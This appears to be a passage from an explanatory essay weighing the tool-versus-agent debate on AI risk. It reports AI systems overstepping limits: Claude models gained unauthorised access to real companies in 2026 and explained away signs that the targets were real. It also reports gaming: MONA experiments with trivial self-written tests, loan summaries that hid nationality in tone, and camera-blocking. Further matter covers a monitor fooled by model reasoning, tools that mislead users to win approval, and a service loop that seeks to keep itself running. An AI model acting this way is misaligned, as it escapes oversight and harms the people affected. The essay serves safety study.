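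Similarly, a language model that endlessly repeated the word "blah" would soon predict its own next word almost perfectly. GPT-3 didn't do this because its training rewarded it for predicting human text one word at a time, not for making its future text easier to predict.

These examples make it less likely that training on short episodes produces long-term goals, though it could still happen by accident, as noted in a footnote. The argument also weakens as developers start to reward the results of longer tasks.

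### The arithmetic of long tasks

An agent working through a long task has to avoid or repair mistakes at every step. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and any failure ruins the task, the chance of completing n steps is pⁿ.

| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps at which the odds are even | Steps at which success is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
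| 99% | 37% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising an agent's per-step reliability from 99% to 99.9% makes the longest task it has an even chance of completing ten times as long, though the gain looks trivial on a test of single steps. In the weather example, by contrast, making the measurements 1,000 times as accurate added only 20 days to the forecast. Better reasoning therefore helps a lot over a long horizon when the main difficulty is the agent's own mistakes, but further improvements in analysis soon add little when the difficulty is a chaotic environment.

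An agent can also achieve this improvement by checking its work. If it makes a mistake on 1% of steps but notices and repairs nine in ten of those mistakes, its effective success rate is 99.9% per step. The formula simplifies real tasks, where some steps are much harder than others and one early misunderstanding can cause many later failures.

### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress on long tasks with a *time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes about half the time, where length is the time a skilled human needs, not the time the AI takes. The original version used 170 tasks related to software and research. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the testers estimate how long a human expert would take on each task,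 then fit a curve relating the model's chance of success to that time.

According to Newsroom America, the time horizon of the best models doubled every four months on METR's original chart. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) updated the chart with tasks that take people far longer and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an early-2026 estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. If the horizon kept doubling every four months from there, it would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in roughly 30 months.

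The exact time horizons are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because the benchmark had too few very long tasks for a more precise estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling every four months, an error that large would move the extrapolated date by only about five months.

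A more important doubt is whether the results apply to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's results with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. One extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success on September 1, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). Naam blames the gap on benchmarks that favour clear-cut tasks because software can grade them.

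Without the extrapolation, the gap is smaller but still large. The 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is at 50% success, which would correspond to about 4 hours at 80% under the simple formula above. That is about 20 times as long as 12 minutes, and Opus 4.6 was released months earlier.

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. If agents failed only because of mistakes spread evenly through a task, an agent that completes 46% of three-hour tasks should complete 80% of 50-minute tasks. Naam's figure is 12 minutes rather than 50, which suggests that agents also fail many short tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as unclear instructions.

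### Choosing the next experiment

Research is closer to strategy than most coding is, because it requires a series of decisions that each depend on earlier results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The tested model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran the experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one powerful AI chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the standard.

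The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning the human needed about that many times as much computing time to reach the same score. This efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no acceleration.

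Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. A simple rule that repeats the previous score had an average error of 0.61, on a scale that adjusts for how much scores usually change. Because repeats of the same experiment vary randomly, the lowest possible error was about 0.21. The models have closed about half the gap between the rule and this limit, and their error falls by only about 0.05 a year. They have become much more efficient experimenters while their predictions have improved slowly. This fits the idea that a good strategist can rely on feedback and revision without predicting very far ahead.

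The feedback was unusually good, though, because scoring an attempt typically took less than ten minutes. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the human standard to 0.54. With only four problems, this drop was not statistically significant. It may also make the model look worse than it is, because the humans could see their scores.

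None of the 540 official submissions the researchers examined contained a newly invented method. Most adjusted or combined existing ones. The human experts' submissions contained none either, so this may reflect the problems as much as the models. But in the attempts the researchers reviewed, the best humans were better at judging whether a result was significant. They measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that.

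### Judgment without a score

TasteVal gave the models a problem to solve, and AI systems seem weaker at choosing one. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found that the newest models designed better studies than the published work of a leading political scientist, but mostly failed to pick better questions. In one task from METR's latest tests, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments.

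*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of real biology experiments and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best agents met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted past results well but rarely chose the right next step, although one-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge.

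The results conflict on which part of choosing is difficult. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI research proposals with the papers researchers later published. It found that the agents were better at identifying the general directions a field would take than at turning them into the specific approaches researchers pursued. Hall and Myers found nearly the opposite, that design was the stronger skill.

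These comparisons could also underestimate a model with unusually good judgment. TASTE measures agreement with researchers, LabBench compares answers with what the laboratory decided, and IdeaTaste checks for ideas that humans also had. A model could therefore lose points for proposing something better than the humans did. It would be fairer to carry out the different proposals and compare the results, but that is slow and expensive.

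OpenAI divides the work in much the same way. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still decide what to research and which results to pursue.

### Long tasks and long waits

A task can be long because it takes a lot of work, or because its results take a long time to arrive. Translating a large program into another language might take a person a year, but tests can reveal mistakes within minutes. Deciding whether to enter a new market might take an afternoon, but the company may not learn for five years whether the decision was right. METR's measure is based on how long a task takes a person, so it would count the translation as very long and the decision as short. Even a time horizon of 2,000 hours would therefore be weak evidence of how well a model handles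 strategy that takes years to play out.

Long-term strategy is hard to learn or evaluate because its results are slow and noisy. Suppose a good chief executive adds 2 percentage points to a company's annual return, while luck moves the return up or down by about 30 points in a typical year. The company would need (2 × 30/2)² = 900 years of results for the average benefit to be twice its standard error, a common threshold for evidence.

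AI could shorten this wait because developers can copy a system. If 900 companies used the same AI executive for one year, and their luck was independent, they would produce as much evidence as one company over 900 years. Companies share recessions and fashions, so matching that evidence would take more than 900 companies. A strategy that takes ten years to show results would still take ten years to test. But a chain that used one AI to manage thousands of shops could learn much faster than any human manager which short-term decisions work.

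The amount of useful work lost by restricting an AI's horizon therefore depends heavily on the limit. A ban on pursuing goals over several years would probably sacrifice little at present, since none of these tests shows AI outperforming people at such goals. A limit of one hour would rule out much of the software and research work that agents can now do. With a limit of a few days, a person could still complete a year-long project by giving AI systems one task after another, choosing each based on the last result.

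## Whether a tool is safer than an agent

If people give AI systems one task after another and act on the results themselves, people take every important action. The restriction strategy's second premise is that this arrangement is much less likely to end in catastrophe than letting the systems act. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the best-known case for this premise in May 2012, in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the risks of advanced AI. The institute assumed that an AI with human-level general ability would be an agent, and it wanted to work out how to give such an agent safe goals before anyone built one.

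### Display or execute

In a passage that a LessWrong user reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, Karnofsky gives Google Maps as an example of a tool. Google Maps scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky says that tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the user the action, its probable results and the alternatives.

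His argument has four premises:

1. In nearly all software, calculating the best action is a separate step from carrying it out.
2. Programmers can therefore replace the instruction to execute with an instruction to display.
3. A program that only displays its calculation isn't trying to maximise anything, so it has no reason to trick the user.
4. The user can examine the plan and reject a harmful one.

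Karnofsky concluded that a very capable AI would be far safer as a tool and still extraordinarily useful. It could even help people design a safe agent.

He also answered some objections. If a tool needs more data, it can recommend collecting them instead of going out to get them. If people use a tool to improve itself, they can stop the process after a set number of rounds. He took more seriously the worry that someone would build an agent anyway to gain power. But he thought that anyone so reckless would ignore a theory of safe goals too, so the remedy was security measures to stop them. (The writer Gwern Branwen later argued that agents would also simply outcompete tools.)

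The first premise holds only in part for current systems. Karnofsky was thinking of programs whose steps a programmer writes, and he was not highly confident that all intelligence would divide this way. Developers now train models, so they have no "execute" line of code to delete. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book on AI risk, argues that training AIs to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, whether or not their developers want this. However, a language model's output is still separate from action, because the text it produces does nothing until a person or a scaffold acts on it. A developer can remove the scaffold, but that doesn't establish the third premise, because training may have given the model a tendency to write misleading text.

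### The search for a plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, replied in June with *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (Yudkowsky, 2012). He argues that a tool and an agent would be much more alike in their internal workings than in their outward behavior. Both have to search for good plans, and much of the danger comes from that search.

Karnofsky had sketched a program that goes through all possible actions, predicts each outcome and reports the best. Yudkowsky points out that even Google Maps can't check every route. It takes shortcuts, and on harder problems a program's shortcuts affect which plan it finds. With Rubik's Cube, for example, researchers needed about 30 years to prove that some positions require 20 moves and then to write a program that solves any position in 20. A tool that could outdo people on problems like this would have to do original research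 and write its own programs, so its proposals would be much harder to foresee.

Displaying a plan so that the user can judge it is also difficult. A chess computer's full reason for recommending a move is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence that will produce a cure for cancer, the user may be unable to check that the protein folds as predicted. The programmers could require plans that people understand, but the program would then have to predict how people react to its explanations and choose explanations partly on that basis.

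In the comments, Karnofsky described a tool based on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent. The program would calculate AIXI's best policy, print it by a fixed procedure and answer questions about its effects. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, carry out the policy by other means, and automate more of the process only after it had a good record. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI predicts only its own sensor readings, by combining a huge number of programs that nobody knows how to interpret. He argued that users could tell it to maximise a reading, but not to cure patients, and that they could not understand the printout.

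Karnofsky answered that ordinary software often overcomes problems of this kind. His example was Google Maps, which doesn't represent roads the way a person does but still produces a readable map. Today's language models fall somewhere between Google Maps and AIXI. They explain their advice in plain English, but nobody can fully check the explanation against the computation that produced the advice.

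In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong (2012) thinks that explaining the plan to the user is nearly the whole problem. Even if a powerful tool's plan would kill all humans, it would list only steps such as funding a certain laboratory, emailing a certain politician and typing a long series of commands, and the user would have to rely on the tool's summary of where these lead. If the programmers define a good summary as one that people will later agree was accurate, a plan that ends by altering people's minds so that they agree would score very well. Users can't choose between sample summaries either, because they don't know what the full plans contain. They could test the tool on small problems, but a tool that summarises these well might still fail on a plan that affects the whole world. Armstrong judged a tool slightly safer than an agent, "but not by much".

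### How a tool scores its advice

Armstrong's objection depends on how the tool chooses its advice. Suppose it can recommend plan X or plan Y. X scores 100 on the measure the user gave the tool, but has a serious side effect that the measure leaves out.

| Message | Value if the user follows it | Chance that the user follows it | Expected value of displaying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X, described honestly | 100 | 10% | 10 |
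| Plan Y, described honestly | 60 | 90% | 54 |
| Plan X, with the side effect left out | 100 | 95% | 95 |

A tool that ranks plans by the second column recommends X and has no incentive to hide the side effect. The user will probably refuse and ask for another plan. A tool that ranks messages by the last column has an incentive to deceive the user, even though it only displays text.

Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, makes this distinction in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) in reply to the older worries. He argues that a system can optimise results assuming the client takes a given action, without optimising its own influence on the client's decision. He also grants that competition may favour systems with "perversely appealing messages".

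Developers can accidentally switch from one kind of scoring to the other. If they train a model on whether users liked its answers, they reward persuasive messages as well as good plans. *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (Yoshua Bengio, September 2026) uses this to explain why chatbots flatter people. Raters often prefer text that tells them what they want to hear over text that is true. So Karnofsky's third premise can fail for a chatbot that only answers questions, even though nobody asked it to deceive.

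The fourth premise can fail because users stop checking. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is harmful and a manager reviews 20 plans a day, at ten minutes each. She will see a harmful plan about once every 50 working days, or once in roughly 167 hours of reading. Those hours are worth paying for if a bad plan could destroy the company, but for most plans they will look like a waste, particularly after a year without a problem.

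### Tools that recommend agents

Two years later, Armstrong returned to the subject in *Tools want to become agents* (2014), which imagines asking a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with its owner's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be the most capable of them. For almost any goal, the best plan would therefore be to turn the tool into an agent with that goal. This step might not be explicit in the plan. The tool could become an agent as a side effect, or the plan could lead the owner to keep coming back for advice and always follow it.

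Commenters objected that a tool is passive. If someone asks it to do a task and stop, it will stop, just as Google Maps doesn't give directions to Timbuktu to someone who asked about Tunbridge Wells. Armstrong answered that a tool that stops after making a suggestion can still suggest building an agent. This seems right, and it doesn't require any scheming. A chatbot asked how to keep a website running overnight may well suggest setting up an AI agent to watch it, and that could be good advice.

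The argument applies only to tools whose options include software. It doesn't apply to Google Maps, which chooses among roads, because no route could turn it into an agent.

According to SuperSummary's study guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a tool's search could also find dangerous solutions or develop agent-like behaviour that nobody planned. For example, a program searching for a new drug might have to decide which simulations to run and how to divide its computing time between them, so it would be pursuing subgoals before it displayed any results.

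Most of these objections concern tools that search widely. They are much weaker against a model-light tool, such as the decision tree for heart-attack patients.

| Objection | Model-light tool with a fixed list of answers | Tool that searches widely |
|---|---|---|
| It finds a harmful plan that nobody thought of | No, though it can pick the wrong answer | Yes |
| It misleads the user to get a plan accepted | Only if training rewarded approval | Yes, if it scores messages by their effects |
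| It recommends turning itself into an agent | No | Yes, if its options include software |
| Its internal process becomes agent-like | Unlikely for a simple rule | Possible |
| Users stop checking its answers | Yes | Yes |
| Someone uses it to do harm | Yes | Yes |

Language models are hard to classify as either tools or agents. They can answer without an explicit search, but their answers can be almost any text, including plans and computer programs. The Sokoban agent learned to plan from rewards alone, so a network may search even if nobody programmed it to.

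### General ability from many services

If wide search makes a tool dangerous, one response is to use many tools and give each a small task. Drexler's report describes such a future, which he calls comprehensive AI services. *Book Review*, on the blog Slate Star Codex, introduces the idea as future AI that looks a lot like current AI, but better. Companies would build AI systems for particular tasks, such as translating a document, designing a component or developing new AI services. Together, these systems could eventually do anything a general agent could do, and agents would be one product among many.

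A system with a bounded task can still know a lot about the world. Drexler thinks a translation service could draw on such knowledge and have superhuman ability while remaining safe, because its task is only to translate. This matters because capable systems tend to need broad knowledge. Larger tasks would also be divided into parts. One service could propose designs for a bridge, another could test them in simulation, and engineers could choose between them. Human guidance would help here, since a client usually has preferences about a bridge that nobody wrote down in advance.

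He argues that a collection of services is not equivalent to a single agent, even if some of the services are agents. People can also set services to check each other's work. But he thinks relying on services would only reduce the problem of controlling general agents, not solve it, and that services could help people build dangerous agents. He also calls for further study of how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging in a system of services.

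### Three services and a loop

Such behaviour can emerge from very ordinary parts. Suppose an online shop buys three programs. A classifier reads a customer's message and scores how satisfied the customer seems, from 0 to 100. A text generator writes whatever a prompt asks for. A scheduler keeps a list of tasks and starts each one at its set time. An employee then writes a short program that connects them:

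1. The scheduler passes on the next task, such as answering complaints about late parcels.
2. The text generator writes the emails, and the program sends them.
3. The classifier scores the customers' replies.
4. The program shows the text generator all past tasks and scores, and asks which new task would raise the average score most.
5. The scheduler adds that task to its list, and the loop repeats.

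The combination acts by itself to get a higher score, so it is an agent. It also has a long horizon, because its task list persists and it has no instruction to stop, although the text generator does not retain a prompt after answering it. If the generator compares several possible tasks before naming one in step 4, the combination also plans, in a crude way.

At first the loop might offer refunds for late parcels, as the shop's owner hoped. Later it might find that customers write much warmer replies if it promises them a discount for doing so. If the contract for its server is about to expire, renewing the contract is also a good task, because a loop that isn't running can't raise the score. Nobody gave it the goal of surviving, but staying in operation is useful for almost any continuing goal, so it is what Bengio and others call an instrumental goal.

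The owner can restore control by having a person choose the next task in step 4, so that the programs work on one task at a time, or read and send the emails in step 2, so that the programs only advise. But a loop that runs once a minute generates 1,440 tasks a day, and a person who spent two minutes on each would need 48 hours. Limiting what the programs can do would be more practical, for example by letting them send emails but not spend money.

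This supports Drexler's claim that a set of services need not be an agent, but an inspector who tested each of the three programs separately would find nothing wrong. A safety case for narrow services therefore has to cover both the services and the connections customers are likely to add.

### Harm without goals

A system can also do a lot of damage without planning or pursuing any goal of its own. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to a 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight was updating the program that sent its customers' orders to stock exchanges, and a technician copied the new code to only seven of eight servers. The new code reused an old setting, which on the eighth server still switched on a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003.

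The old function was supposed to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold the amount the customer wanted. But Knight had moved the code that kept count, so the function never stopped. While handling 212 customer orders, it made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight's staff made things worse by removing the new code from the other seven servers, which switched on the old function there too. Before the market opened, the system had sent employees 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them.

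Knight's trading program did harm without a world model or a long-term aim, so lacking them isn't enough to make a narrow, short-sighted system safe. It could make about 1,500 trades a second without approval, and the harm stopped when people shut it down. A version that displayed each trade for approval could not have lost the money, but it would have been useless because the business depends on speed. The losses were ruinous for the firm but fell far short of a catastrophe, partly because the program could only trade.

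Pure tools can do harm too, because everyone who relies on the same tool shares its errors. If all doctors use a program that recommends the wrong dose for patients with a rare kidney condition, a second opinion from another doctor won't help.

People with bad intentions can also use tools. A program that predicts which molecules are toxic can help a chemist avoid them or a poisoner find them. In *Superintelligence 15*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, Grace (2014) relays his warning that people could misuse a question-answering system even if it worked as intended. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attempts to use its Claude models for harmful purposes, including cyberattacks, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. People supplied the harmful goals in these cases, so removing a model's own goals would not have stopped them, although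 removing its ability to act might have slowed some of their projects.

### The incidents of 2026

Until recently, most of the evidence that agents are more dangerous came from thought experiments and artificial tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were doing security exercises that required them to break into a practice target and retrieve secret information. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Each run lasted between 10 and 34 hours, with no human input.

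Anthropic judged the models reckless, because they kept pursuing the exercise when this could do harm, and biased in their reasoning, because they explained away evidence that the systems they had reached were real. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. It became much less likely to continue when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

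The models did harm by pursuing a small, assigned goal without enough regard for anything else. None of them pursued a goal beyond its exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what it had done, so they were not the ambitious, deceptive agents that the Singularity Institute had feared.

The same models would probably not have caused these incidents as tools. A person carrying out each step would have had many chances to notice that the target was a real organisation. But using models only as tools may not be the only remedy. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, and reliably isolated models can still work as agents.

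Isolation can fail, and it can't be used when an agent needs the internet for its work. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model also took unauthorised actions.

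The investigation also produced some evidence on Armstrong's worry about explanations. Anthropic tested whether an AI monitor would have caught the Mythos 5 incident by reading the record afterwards. The monitor flagged about 50% of the model's actions when it couldn't read the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning convinced it that the environment was a simulation. In another incident the reasoning helped, and the monitor caught the model only because the model had written down the harm it was doing. A human reviewer might be harder to fool than this monitor, but someone who approves a tool's plans would face the same difficulty, since an explanation can either reveal a problem or persuade the reviewer that there isn't one.

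It is hard to say how common such behaviour is. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, most of them from its own tests and training, and found no other incident as severe as these four. But in a simulated version of its own incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always said first, correctly, that they thought the environment was simulated, so they might behave better in a real one. However, Mythos 5 said the same thing in the real incident, so this offers little reassurance.

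Bengio attributes AI misbehaviour to how models are trained. They first learn to imitate text by people who were pursuing goals. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for solving problems, completing tasks and pleasing human raters. The trained model behaves as if it were still seeking rewards, and a more capable model is better at finding ways to get them. Bengio therefore expects misbehaviour to become more severe as capabilities grow, unless developers change how they train the most advanced models.

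Anthropic's findings support the first part of this account better than they support the forecast. A model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system carried out a simulated attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary models never did. This suggests that rewarding a model on some tasks can produce dangerous behaviour on very different ones. But biased reasoning has become less common in Anthropic's newest models, which are at least as capable as earlier ones, and it did not increase during reinforcement learning. Extra training on impossible tasks, which rewarded the model only for accepting failure, seems to have reduced it. Anthropic left early versions of this training out of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake.

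If Bengio is right about the cause, disconnecting a model from other software prevents it from acting on its goals, but the goals remain and can still influence its advice. *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks* therefore sets out his proposal for Scientist AI, a generally intelligent system intended to have neither goals nor the means of acting.

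## Methods for keeping an AI system narrow, short-sighted or without goals

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) set out Scientist AI in detail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The system would know about almost everything and have no goals. Other methods limit a system's skills, or limit how far ahead its training rewards it for looking. Researchers have tried both limits in small experiments, but Scientist AI is so far only a proposal.

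### Training on one domain

The simplest way to make a narrow system is to train it only on its own domain. KataGo was trained only on Go, so it can't help anyone write a computer virus. But the best system in a domain is now often general. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, note that the strongest models for mathematics and programming can also answer questions about Roman history and home cooking. They investigated whether a network sometimes needs broad training to learn a narrow skill.

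The test task uses strings of 64 bits (ones and zeros) and four switches. Each switch stands for four positions in the string, which the network has to discover. When only one switch is on, the network has to say whether the number of ones in that switch's four positions is odd or even. When all four are on, it has to do the same for all 16 positions together.

Of 40 networks trained on a mixture of the four simple tasks and the combined task, 27 learned the combined task within two billion examples. Of 40 networks trained on the combined task alone, none did.

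The combined task is hard to learn directly because someone who knew 15 of the 16 bits could still only guess the answer. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 positions out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. The simple tasks let a network find each group of four separately, so it then only has to combine four answers. Networks with a single hidden layer, which can't easily build one result on another, learned the combined task less often (19 of 40) and much more slowly.

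Michaud and colleagues call the task contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad collection of text. It is unclear which real skills resemble the task. Programming from a written specification presumably does to some degree, since the programmer has to understand the specification first.

### Cutting down a general model

If a skill needs broad training, a developer can train a general model and then remove what the job doesn't require. In *distillation*, a small network learns to reproduce a large one's outputs. *Pruning* deletes parts of the large network, usually with further training to repair the damage. *Unlearning* is further training meant to remove a particular skill.

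Michaud and colleagues pruned a Llama language model with a billion parameters down to a smaller model for predicting Python code. For a given final size and amount of new training data, the pruned model predicted better than one distilled from a larger Llama model or one trained from scratch. It started with an advantage because it kept much of what the original had already learned.

A smaller model isn't necessarily a narrower one. In another experiment with the switches, the team trained networks on two unrelated combined tasks and tried to keep only one. They measured how much disabling each neuron changed the error on the wanted task, then deleted neurons, starting with those that mattered least. Even after they had deleted as many as they could without ruining the wanted task, a little retraining often brought back part of the unwanted one. How much came back depended on the random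 numbers the network had started from.

Adding a penalty worked better. The team trained the network further on the wanted task, so as to minimise

error on the wanted task + λ × (sum of the sizes of all neurons)

where a neuron's size is the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pulls a neuron's weights towards zero with the same force however small they already are, so a neuron that does nothing for the wanted task shrinks until it has no effect. After this, the team could not recover the unwanted task however many or few neurons they deleted.

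That success was on a toy problem. The team did not test what the pruned Llama models could still do outside Python, and one result gives some reason for pessimism. After retraining, deleting neurons at random worked about as well as deleting the ones that seemed to matter least for Python. The model's knowledge of Python seems to be spread across the network, so there is no obvious set of unrelated neurons to remove.

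Michaud and colleagues connect this to a more basic uncertainty about how general models work. If a general model is a large collection of separate skills, as the crude rules that language models use for arithmetic might suggest, a developer should in principle be able to extract one skill without weakening it. If the model's ability comes from a single general algorithm, a narrow model may never be as good as a general one.

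Cutting a general model down to a narrow one also requires someone to build the general model first. The developer then has to protect the general model from theft and resist the temptation to sell it.

Training a general model for one job can also change its behaviour elsewhere. *Emergent misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025), which Bengio and colleagues cite, found that further training on a narrow task can make a language model broadly misaligned. The same pattern appears in the Anthropic model that learned to exploit flaws in its reward system and then carried out attacks in a simulation. A developer who specialises a model this way therefore needs to test it on other tasks too.

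### Removing the reward for long plans

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with rewards that arrive later. This teaches an agent to take actions that help it later, but it can also teach the agent to manipulate its own evaluation. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) study *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps.

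Their remedy is myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, or MONA. It trains each action only on

immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways whose point the overseer can see.

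In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. A second model graded whether the tests were correct, but not whether they covered the whole problem.

| Tests the agent writes | Reward for the tests | Reward for the code | Ordinary training credits the tests with | MONA credits the tests with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
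| Varied | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Trivial | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

Ordinary training favours trivial tests because they make it easier to write code that passes, while MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer them. In experiments, the ordinary agent, asked to sort a list, wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's code called Python's sorting function. MONA agents earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

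In a second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The agent scored +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could have averaged at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

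The ordinary agent scored higher than that, although an automatic monitor found almost no mention of nationality in its summaries. The agent had hidden nationality in their tone. For one applicant, a teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it praised her "very low debt-to-income ratio" when she was Welsh but warned that she had "very little disposable income" when she was English. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

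The monitor may not have taught the ordinary agent to hide what it was doing. The team once reversed the monitor's reward by mistake, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, but it still used tone instead.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid on which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both and collect two rewards. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports exact figures from the original team's data. The ordinary agent blocked the camera and cheated in 91.5% of episodes, while the MONA agent never did and completed the task as intended in 99.9%. MONA could also retrain an agent that started out always cheating, which suggests that it changes the incentive and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering the trick.

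### What short-sighted training costs

MONA can't teach a strategy if the overseer doesn't see its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who had to judge it before seeing the result would probably have given it a low rating.

This doesn't limit MONA to human performance. Suppose the approval for each action equals the score an expert could expect by taking over right after it. An agent that always picks the action with the highest approval does at least as well as the expert, because the expert's action is always among its options.

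But good approval is hard to provide. In Camera Dropbox, the perfect approval came from a program that had already solved the task. When Heath replaced it with classifiers that had learned from examples, the agent in the best run still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained this agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so it may have been too incompetent to cheat.

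Approval based on results is easier to obtain, but it brings back the problem. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from each summary and used the outcome as approval. The agent soon learned to signal nationality to the copy through tone.

MONA also does not prevent hacks that need only one step. A chatbot can flatter its user in a single reply, and a programming agent can write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Developers therefore have to keep each step too small to do serious harm. They can let rewards count over several steps to improve performance, but in Camera Dropbox this also made cheating more common. The agents could safely have a longer horizon when blocking the camera took more boxes, but in a real system nobody would know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

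Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on current systems, since developers can usually detect reward hacking and correct it. They developed the method for systems whose strategies people can no longer judge. MONA itself relies on human judgment, which is more of a problem with such systems, although recognising a good step is easier than devising one.

### Short training, long use

A system whose training rewarded only short tasks can still work towards long-term goals. Farquhar and colleagues point out that language models are trained to predict one token at a time, yet write coherent paragraphs.

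An operator can extend this much further with a scaffold. Suppose a developer trains a model on hour-long tasks and rewards each task separately. An operator then runs it in a loop, like the one that wrote the online shop's emails, with the goal of winning as many customers as possible this year. The model runs 720 times in 30 days, and the scaffold saves its notes, which carry its plan from each hour to the next.

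A myopic agent's rewards in training never depend on a month-long plan, and the agent need not contain a full world model. But a language model has probably learned from its training text how such plans are carried out.

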